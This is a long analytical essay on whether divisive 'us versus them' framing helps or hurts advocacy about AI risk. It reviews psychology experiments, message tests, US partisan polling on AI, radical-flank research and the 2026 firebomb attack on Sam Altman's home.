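*Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) reports that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders. In another experiment, people received insiders' criticism better than outsiders' when it was made in private, but not when the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience. Essays and posts on X are public, so belonging to the group may help their writers less than it would in a meeting.

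### Does inclusive wording help?

The experiment with 827 students cannot show whether what looks like the simplest remedy, replacing "they" with "we", works. Speakers who belonged to the group said "we" and "us", while outsiders said "they" and "them", so part of the difference in how students received the speakers may have come from the pronouns. Outsiders also cannot always say "we" honestly. For example, a campaigner who has never worked at an AI company would mislead readers by writing "we in the laboratories".

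In *Sugaring the Pill* (2008), Hornsey and colleagues tested three ways to soften criticism of people's nationality. Outsiders met less defensiveness when they admitted that their own country had the same fault. Praising the group first also helped, but it helped insiders too, so outsiders still met more defensiveness than insiders did. Saying that the criticism applied only to some members made no difference. This last result suggests that writing "some doomers" or "certain accelerationists" may not make readers in those groups less defensive.

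The same remedies worked differently when the criticism concerned race. When an outsider offered praise, the 827 students' rating of how negative the remarks were fell from 3.88 to 2.67, slightly below the rating for an insider who offered no praise. When the outsider admitted faults in their own group, the rating barely changed, at 3.84. This may be because the speakers admitted to different faults from the ones they criticised, whereas Hornsey's speakers admitted to the same one. Students may also have suspected prejudice and discounted everything else the speaker said.

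Even an explicit appeal to a shared "us" can fail when listeners already see the speaker as an opponent. *Intergroup sensitivity in a divided society* (2024) tested calls for unity on Democratic and Republican voters at three points during the 2020 presidential election. Voters from both parties consistently rejected such calls from the other side, and the announcement of a winner did not change this. Those who suspected bad motives became less willing to be conciliatory, while those who felt more threatened became more willing.

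In a summary for SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists, the researchers recommend that before criticising a group, critics ask its members about good points unrelated to the criticism. In two of the experiments on rebuttal, this kind of affirmation made participants argue less and work better after an outsider criticised them. This is practical in a conversation, but the writer of an article can only approximate it.

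### Blaming elites and blaming immigrants

A message can divide people by telling its readers that someone else has harmed them, without criticising the readers themselves. Bos and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Populism as a Social Identity Frame on Persuasion and Mobilisation*, tested this framing on 7,286 people in 15 countries. Their messages about an economic problem presented ordinary people as an in-group under threat. One version blamed political elites, another immigrants, and a third both. The researchers measured persuasion by whether people agreed with the message about the problem, and mobilisation by whether they were ready to act on it.

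The messages were most persuasive when they blamed elites. Their effect on readers' readiness to act depended more on the reader, and was stronger among people who already felt that they and others like them were getting less than they deserved, which psychologists call relative deprivation. Readers who felt fairly treated might agree with a message without acting on it.

*Start Spreading the News* (2018), by Hameleers and several of the same researchers, looked at political engagement among 15,412 people in 16 countries. Anti-elite messages increased engagement the most, while anti-immigrant messages reduced it the most, so blaming an outside group can make an audience less inclined to act.

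"Us versus them" therefore covers messages with different, even opposite, effects, depending on who "they" are. One plausible reason is that many people believe politicians have power over the economy and a duty to look after it, so blaming them helps explain economic problems. Blaming immigrants may also offend readers who consider it prejudiced. Neither experiment shows why the effects differed, and both measured what people said they would do after reading a single message. Judging when advocates should name an opponent also requires research on real campaigns and collective action.

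### Why attacks look more persuasive than they are

Writers can see how often people share each post, but they rarely run experiments on their readers. *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Each additional word referring to the opposing side, such as its name or one of its politicians' names, was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared.

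Words about the other side predicted sharing better than anything else the researchers measured. Their association with sharing was about 4.8 times as strong as that of negative emotional language and about 6.7 times as strong as that of words that combine morality and emotion, such as "evil". Posts with more words about the other side also drew more "angry" reactions on Facebook. A politician or editor who watched these numbers would have an incentive to mention the other side more often.

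But people can share a post without being persuaded by it. Most people who see a politician's posts have probably chosen to follow that politician, and they can share an attack because they have agreed with it for years. Others share a post to mock it. The politician sees these shares but not the undecided reader who was put off and closed the page. If an attack delights 1,000 supporters and loses 100 people who might have been persuaded, it still looks like a success when judged by shares.

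The study was also observational, so it cannot show that adding an opponent's name to a post causes people to share it. Posts that mention the other party may tend to concern the day's biggest quarrel, which people would have shared anyway. And the study did not measure people's opinions before and after they read the posts. Similarly, Coxon's resignation posts clearly reached many people, with 173 million views, but the view count doesn't show how many of them became more worried about AI.

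### Whom would a divisive article about AI win over?

An article might call for outside inspection of AI laboratories and blame "reckless tech billionaires" for resisting it. Its readers might include a committed Trump supporter, a researcher at one of the laboratories, and a commuter who has hardly thought about AI.

A Trump supporter's response depends a good deal on whether inspection looks like a Democratic cause. If it does, Cohen's results predict a substantial loss of support, because few people know what an inspection of an AI laboratory would involve and a party's position would help them imagine it. The same cue might win over a committed Democrat. After Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax in September 2026, leaving out party names was no longer enough to keep his supporters from seeing the cue. The experiments by Tappin and colleagues suggest that a good argument would still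 move them somewhat, and that explaining what inspectors would do is more useful than urging readers to think for themselves.

These findings about parties apply fairly well to AI when the cue is a political party, but much less well when it is a label like "doomer" or "accelerationist". Cohen's students already belonged to a political side, whereas most of the public belongs to neither camp in the AI debate. Readers outside both camps learn little about what people like themselves think from hearing that "doomers" support inspection, although the word may still put them off by making the supporters sound foolish.

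The researcher at the laboratory may hear the article as an outsider's attack on the profession, even though it names only the billionaires. The intergroup sensitivity effect predicts resentment and a vigorous reply. Coxon had worked at two of the companies he criticised, so his former colleagues might have listened to him more readily than to a campaigner, though he may have lost some of that advantage by addressing the whole public. The strength of the effect here is uncertain because most of the experiments concerned nationality, religion, race or politics, which are harder to leave than an employer or a school of thought. The AI safety and AI ethics camps may fall somewhere in between, since some members have built careers and friendships around the label.

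These studies provide the least evidence about the commuter. Cohen deliberately left such people out, and the effect on bystanders predicts that some would dislike seeing one group attack another. The experiment by Bos and colleagues predicts that blaming an elite would make the article more persuasive, and would make the commuter more willing to act if they already feel unfairly treated. But its participants read about economic trouble, which people can notice in their own lives, whereas the worst harms that AI critics warn about have not happened. The result might apply better to an article about lost jobs or electricity bills than to one about extinction.

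Either side in the dispute over AI could gain from blaming an elite. The pause letter complained about tech leaders, and Andreessen complained about experts. If the tactic works, it should work against whichever group readers already see as the elite. Only tests of actual messages about AI can show which group that is.

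## What do message tests and polls about AI show?

A direct test of us-versus-them framing would give some people a warning about AI that blames a group, and others the same warning without the blame. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run from August to November 2026, comes close by changing which of their own groups people have in mind. Participants say what they expect AI to do, reflect on one of their identities, such as their economic position, and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. If the identity affects how they divide the money, reminding readers which group they belong to changes which AI problems they care about. The experiment would not show what happens when a writer also names an opponent.

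Surveys can show whether party and opinion are correlated, but not why. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats favored all four limits on AI output in the survey more than other parties' supporters did. The paper suggests that they were following their parties' leaders, but people who already wanted such limits may also have been drawn to those parties.

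### A politician's speech about automation

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. About 3,300 read no message. The rest read one of three short statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The third combined the two.

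Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could then choose from three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. Of those who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced this by about three points. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, made no significant difference to willingness to sign, even though it had increased support for government intervention. Only about 3% of participants actually signed a petition.

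The subtitle of this working paper, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than the result, because the most alarming of the three statements did not reduce mobilization potential. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the politician from the effect of the message, because no participants read the same words from a scientist or a trade unionist. The paper does not mention a party for the invented politician. In a follow-up about two months later with 2,991 of the participants, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

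The optimistic statement worked mainly on pessimists, and the pessimistic one increased worry about lost jobs mostly among optimists, so the statements did not push people further into the views they already held. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. This fits the finding by Tappin and colleagues that arguments still move people whose own side disagrees. In 2024, though, neither American party had taken a strong position on AI, so participants had few party loyalties to defend, and they would have had more after Trump's posts of September 2026.

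### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 and tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. A message scores zero if people choose it as most and least compelling equally often.

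Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

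According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but the results varied by group. It came last or second to last for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme was also tested with only three sentences, a small sample of what could be written about it. The mental health score fell sharply because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero.

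The ranking does not show how strong any message is, because the researchers did not compare people who had read a message with people who had not. The lowest-ranked theme might still move many readers, or the top one only a few. Hoes and Gilardi did make that comparison and found that headlines about catastrophe changed what people believed, but people can believe a warning without signing anything.

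The survey also preceded the events of 2026, when AI agents hacked a company and Coxon resigned. By October 2026, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his first concern was losing his job, then brought up *The Terminator*. People like him may not separate jobs from control of AI as neatly as a message test does.

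Even a perfect test of themes would be only indirect evidence about us-versus-them framing, because a message's theme and its out-group are separate choices. A campaign could write "AI may do away with many entry-level jobs" or "Tech billionaires want to replace you with a machine." Both are about jobs, but only the second gives the reader an opponent. Trippenbach and colleagues compared the themes of jobs and extinction, but testing whether an opponent helps would require comparing those two sentences.

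Inequality is the theme closest to a division between groups, and it did poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it most strongly. This need not contradict the evidence from Bos and colleagues that blaming elites makes a message more persuasive, because a message can deplore inequality without blaming anyone. Some people also already have an opponent in mind. In a focus group for the same research programme, a participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only money in AI. In the programme's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

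The paper comes from people at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They want campaigns to use their results, and they advise advocates to start with everyday harms. They also take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to make it look like a weak theme. This makes the finding that it is weak somewhat more credible.

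Their explanation is harder to accept. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. In a footnote addressed to readers in the AI safety community, they write that "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message of existential risk. The footnote is itself us-versus-them framing, because it divides the public into people who can face the truth and people who can't, and places the writers and those readers in the first group. It resembles the view attributed to Michael Vassar in 2010, that people put off by the message were not worth having.

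### Andrew Ng's objection

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to choosing messages in this way. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in his newsletter, he discusses a large message test by a British group. This was probably a different study, since it also covered the environment, but it similarly found that messages about extinction failed, while messages about job loss and harm to children motivated people. Ng writes that he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, although he deeply disagrees. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI".

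He thinks such campaigns produce bad laws. In his account, oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear energy, which held it back and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He expects exaggerated fears of AI to do similar damage by keeping its benefits from people. He accepts that warfare, lost jobs and children's welfare, the subjects of messages that test well, all deserve serious attention. He suggests asking whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whichever concern seems likely to sway the public at the time.

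That is a reasonable question to ask of an advocate whose main fear is extinction but who talks to parents about chatbots. Under Yudkowsky's old rule of "invariance under the whole story", a parent who later learned the advocate's main reason should not feel deceived. Trippenbach and colleagues were not replying to Ng, but they offer a partial answer. They argue that the laws people might demand after a chatbot contributes to a suicide, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. An advocate who believes this can openly campaign for audits on both grounds. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that such a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots, which would do little to prevent extinction.

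Ng's language is more divisive than his argument requires. He writes of an "anti-AI coalition" whose messages are spread by lobbyists, alarmist politicians, companies that want to hobble competitors and people looking for attention. He also says that "doomsayers" pushed the argument about extinction until "our community beat it back". A parent who worries about chatbots and has never heard of any coalition could feel accused of spreading propaganda. His objection applies to both sides, since some election ads funded by the AI industry also used whatever would appeal locally.

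### Have Republicans and Democrats moved apart?

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results to June 2026. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

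| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. This is issue polarisation, since the parties are moving in opposite directions, but the gap between them in 2026 was only half as wide as in 2021. Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the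 next 20 years. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans expected this, compared with 75% and 68% in 2026.

The change of president may explain part of this. Democrats' concern held steady between 2023 and 2024, then rose ten points after Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry. But Republicans' concern had begun to fall while Biden was still president, so something else must also have contributed to that drop.

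The size of the party gap on regulation depends heavily on the question. In May 2026, pollsters for Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. Among all respondents, 66% did, up six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its finding that most Republicans want more regulation is broadly consistent with the Fox poll.

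Democrats and Republicans differed more on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is developing. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

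The partisan gap was far larger when a question named politicians. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The Annenberg and Fox questions cover different things, so the names alone do not account for the difference. Still, advocates will find more agreement if they ask people whether they want AI regulated than if they ask whether they trust Trump to regulate it.

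Republicans and Democrats trust different regulators even when no politician is named. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Among the voters Fox polled, six in ten Democrats favoured working with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Amodei's plan to slow AI down depends on international coordination, which is one of the points on which American voters disagree most. A proposal for domestic safety tests would start with more support from Republicans.

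### Disagreement and dislike

These polls don't measure affective polarisation, or growing dislike between groups. None includes questions about whether people who fear AI would mind having a neighbour who welcomes it, or whether either group thinks the other is stupid or dishonest.

There is some evidence that Republicans and Democrats have diverged in their views of AI companies. A reputation survey by Axios and the pollster Harris, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that the two groups had roughly the same view in 2024. By 2026, Democrats' opinions had become much less favourable and Republicans' had improved. This divide could lead partisans to treat the companies as allies or enemies, but the survey result doesn't measure what voters think of each other.

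Voters did not clearly favor either party on AI. In April 2026 they preferred Democrats to handle it by 51% to 46%, a gap Fox News (2026) described as within the margin of error. By September, Republicans had a small advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026). A month later, few respondents to an Associated Press and NORC survey thought either party was better on the issue.

Data centres show that an issue can help one party even when most voters in both parties agree on it. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit polls from the November midterms found large majorities against having a data centre built nearby. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A campaign that portrayed Republicans as supporters of data centres would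 have been wrong about most of them.

### Is AI following climate change?

The political scientist Deborah Guber wrote in 2013 that American partisans had moved apart on climate change even as the evidence grew. If AI follows the same course, stronger evidence of danger will not bring the parties together, and may coincide with a wider gap. Trump compared AI to climate change in his posts of September 2026.

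Some of the figures are consistent with people taking their views on AI from party leaders. AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, while concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. The change was concentrated among liberals and conservatives, who are probably more likely than moderates to follow party leaders. When the Associated Press and NORC asked about priorities for AI, Democrats put more weight on the environment, and Republicans put more on economic growth and competition with China. The parties have similar priorities in debates about energy.

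Other figures do not fit this account well. Republicans were initially the more worried party, so Democrats' greater concern in 2026 was not an old ideological difference that had steadily widened. Majorities of both parties want more regulation. Pew conducted its survey in June, before the president began calling the warnings a hoax, so it cannot show what happened afterward. The later YouGov and Associated Press polls found wider gaps, but they used different questions. Pew's next survey should give a better idea of whether Republicans followed the president.

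*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) helps explain why AI began differently. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early support for AI policy came from both parties, partly because legislators had no established party line to follow and no settled coalitions to join. The paper identifies four things that could divide legislators: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which interest groups take part, and which part of government handles the issue. By autumn 2026 the first three were evident. One side spoke of losing control of AI and the other of losing to China, they disagreed about mandatory outside evaluation, and both had super PACs.

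The parties may have disagreed about policy tools before the change in public concern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were less supportive of government regulation of AI than Democratic officials in surveys from 2022 and 2023. In the general public at that time, Pew found that Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Someone can take a danger seriously and still oppose regulation, so advocates should not assume that a Republican who objects to a new agency thinks AI is safe.

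There is also less evidence available to settle the disagreement about extinction than the one about climate change. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. New evidence could in principle narrow that gap, but American partisans moved apart on climate change even though scientists had decades of temperature records. Nobody can have a comparable record of AI causing extinction, so voters will have to judge that warning from forecasts and smaller accidents, which leaves more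 room for them to rely on their parties.

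## What happens to the reputation of those who divide?

A divisive message can change what people think of the speaker, the speaker's organisation, and the cause. These reputations can change separately, so a reader may find a campaigner insufferable and still sign the petition. But damage to one can spread to another, a warning made in the 2010 LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute.

Psychologists have measured this kind of spread in other movements, mainly environmentalism and animal rights. They studied activists with an unpopular image and protests with unpopular tactics, but did not test us-versus-them framing itself. Calling opponents "Luddites" in an essay is different from blocking a motorway, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

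### Activists nobody wants to resemble

Many people agree that society should treat the environment better but do little about it. In *The ironic impact of activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) tested whether the image of activists was part of the reason. Across five studies of feminists and environmentalists, they found that negative stereotypes of activists as militant and eccentric made people less willing to associate with activists or follow their recommendations.

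One comparison varied only whether the advocate of greener behaviour was a "typical" environmentalist, an "atypical" one, or someone the researchers did not define. Participants felt less motivated to change their behaviour when the typical environmentalist recommended it, according to a passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*. The University of Toronto, where Bashir worked, reported that the research on environmentalism had 140 American participants, recruited online. That is a small sample, and people who feel motivated to recycle may not do so.

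If the result carries over to AI, a speaker can lose influence because of a group's reputation before saying anything objectionable. An engineer whom a newspaper introduces as "a doomer" or "an accelerationist" might persuade fewer readers than if the newspaper had introduced them by profession. A divisive label may therefore harm the people it describes and not the writer who uses it.

Bashir cautioned that the research concerned how people see activists, and that real activists may not be militant or eccentric. Her team also warned, in a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, that "seemingly zealous dedication to a social cause may backfire". Later research summarised by SPSP found that stereotypes of activists vary and can be positive. The public may therefore not picture AI campaigners the way Bashir's participants pictured environmentalists.

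### Extreme protest and its neighbours

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protest actions by movements on the left and the right, including animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways, vandalised property or did other things that seemed harmful or very disruptive. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. The protests alienated sympathisers as well as neutral observers.

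The dilemma in the title is that extreme protests attract more attention than moderate ones. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments remove this advantage, because every participant reads about a protest, whereas outside the laboratory many people never hear of a quiet one. Suppose a march wins over two of every hundred people who hear about it, and a road blockade wins over one. If ten times as many people hear about the blockade, it gains five times as many supporters. But if the blockade instead puts off one person in every hundred, the extra coverage means that it puts off more people. Comparing moderate and extreme protests cannot show which of these is happening. The researchers also acknowledge, according to PsyPost (2020), that some activists are not trying to win public support. These activists may be expressing outrage at a situation they don't expect to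 change.

An extreme group can also affect the reputation of more moderate groups in its movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, showed 2,772 people descriptions of two organisations in the same movement, one after the other. The first description varied and the second was always the same.

In an animal rights experiment with 1,116 participants, the first of two groups was described as either peaceful or radical. The peaceful version held marches and teach-ins. The radical version blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and some of its members advocated violence against farmers. Support for the radical version was 2.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.94 for the peaceful one. The second group held demonstrations with singing and speeches, and support for it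 was higher among people who had just read about the radical tactics (5.25) than among everyone else (5.01).

The climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, had a similar result. On a 100-point scale, radical tactics by one group raised support for a moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 48.9 to 53.1. Simpson and colleagues attribute this to contrast. A group that lobbies and runs training courses looks less radical next to people throwing stones at cars than it would alone, and readers identify with it more. Party affiliation made no difference to the effect.

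Feinberg's and Simpson's findings can both be true because they mostly concern different reputations. A group that vandalises property loses support, as it did in both sets of experiments, while another group that does not gains some. The findings on support for the cause itself are harder to reconcile. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that it fell, but Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for wider goals such as climate policy. One possible reason is that all of Simpson's participants also read about a moderate group, so people who disliked the tactics could see another way to support the cause.

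Simpson's experiments also varied what the first group wanted. Only extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group. Extreme demands did not, whether the group wanted to end all human use of animals or, in the climate experiment, all fossil fuel use within a year. The group that wanted to end all human use of animals also had much less support itself, scoring 2.53 compared with 4.46 for a group that wanted better farms. A peaceful AI campaign that demands a complete and permanent halt may therefore lose support without doing much for allies who want milder regulation.

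The benefit to moderates is modest and may disappear under hostile press coverage. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast easy to see. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are one. Trump's officials tried something like this in September 2026, when they treated effective altruists and AI companies that wanted a slowdown as a single movement.

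Later evidence is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one with 485 people in Britain and one with 455 in the United States. A radical group increased support for moderate activists in the British experiment but not in the American one, where support for the radicals fell. Researchers also surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. However, everyone in the country was exposed to the same news, so the survey had no comparison group that had missed the protest.

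### What does the public think of people who warn about AI?

To find out whether the AI safety movement has damaged its reputation, a pollster would need to measure how many people have heard of it, what they think of it, and how both have changed. The polls by Pew, Fox News, and the Associated Press and NORC were about AI, its effects and its regulation, so they provide little evidence of what people think of effective altruists, organisations such as MIRI, or "doomers". The Axios and Harris survey measured the reputations of AI companies, not those of the movement.

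Support for regulation is a poor substitute for such a poll because, as Bashir's work implies, people can want what a movement wants and still avoid its members. The public may also dislike a movement without turning against its aims. In October 2026, a month after the White House began attacking effective altruists, most Americans still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The attacks had not made the cause unpopular, although support might have been higher without them. Many people may never have noticed the attacks, or never connected them with their own worries about AI.

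The choice of name would affect any such poll. "AI safety" sounds like something everybody favours, and people might approve of it without knowing that a movement uses the name. "Doomer" is an insult, so a question containing it would partly measure how people react to insults. Some respondents also claim to recognise whatever a pollster mentions. The pollster could roughly estimate how many do by including an invented organisation in the list.

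### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a firebomb ignited an outside gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college.

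The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) sets out the federal allegations. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw the firebomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters. There he allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers say they found him with kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

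Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. These carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces two federal charges, one concerning explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and one concerning an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's mental illness to win favour with a billionaire. The district attorney replied that the attack was targeted and that she would have brought the same charges whoever the victim was. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* reports both statements. The judge who kept Moreno-Gama in custody accepted that he might be seriously ill, but cited the "lengthy" planning and the danger to the public, according to Courthouse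 News.

In June, police were trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Ward's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

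Journalists quickly connected the case to the dispute over AI. Fortune published a report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) of the Associated Press under a headline that called the accused an "AI doomer". Some readers would have first met the word there, applied to a man accused of attempted murder. If stereotypes work as Bashir's studies suggest, such a headline could harm peaceful people who go by the same label. Groups that clearly reject violence might instead benefit from the contrast that Simpson and colleagues found, provided readers can tell them apart from the accused.

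The Vietnamese news site Znews reported in *Lý do CEO OpenAI bị đốt nhà* that the suspect in the attack on the OpenAI CEO's home appeared to have a connection with Pause AI, which campaigns to pause AI development because of the risk of extinction. An apparent connection could mean anything from active membership to reading a group's posts. The Justice Department's announcement does not accuse any organisation of taking part.

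### Did apocalyptic rhetoric contribute?

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that talk of catastrophe may be making attacks on the tech industry more likely. Abrams reasons that people who think the world is about to end tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. On this account, when the heads of AI companies call their own technology a threat to humanity, more people come to believe that the end is near, and a few of them act on it.

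Abrams notes that before the attack, Moreno-Gama told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a small cult-like group linked to six deaths. Its leader, Ziz LaSota, came from the rationalist community and gradually began to see AI as a threat that justified violence, though Abrams adds that LaSota does not represent that community. In the other examples, which don't involve AI, the Islamic State used prophecies of the end of the world to recruit followers and excuse brutality, and some white supremacists attack infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society.

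These cases show that violent people sometimes hold apocalyptic beliefs, but not how often such beliefs lead to violence. Another of Abrams's figures suggests that they very rarely do. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is more than 100 million people, and almost none of them have carried out a firebombing.

Organisations that warn of extinction can also reply that keeping quiet about a danger they believe is real would put lives at risk too. They campaign for laws and treaties, which gives frightened people something peaceful to do. They also have a selfish reason to oppose violence, since Feinberg's experiments suggest that it would reduce their support. They are not the only source of the rhetoric either. Abrams quotes Elon Musk, as well as Altman himself, who told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause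 "significant harm to the world".

None of these replies rules out the possibility that a warning harmless to most readers pushed one vulnerable person towards violence. But Abrams's remedy, a narrative based on "facts and not fear", is difficult to follow. A researcher who believes the chance of extinction is 10% cannot report that estimate without frightening someone. The researcher can still avoid exaggerating it, explain where it comes from, and say plainly that it does not justify attacking people.

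To show that rhetoric contributed to the attack, investigators would have to establish what Moreno-Gama read or heard, when he encountered it, and whether his plans changed afterwards. They would also have to consider what he would have done without it. If he was psychotic, he might have become violent whatever people were saying about AI, with the public argument determining only whom he attacked. He might also not have attacked anyone. Researchers can't tell which is true from a single case. Attacks on AI executives are too rare to compare attack rates reliably, so researchers would probably have to test whether warnings change people's approval of violence, which is a much weaker measure than violence itself.

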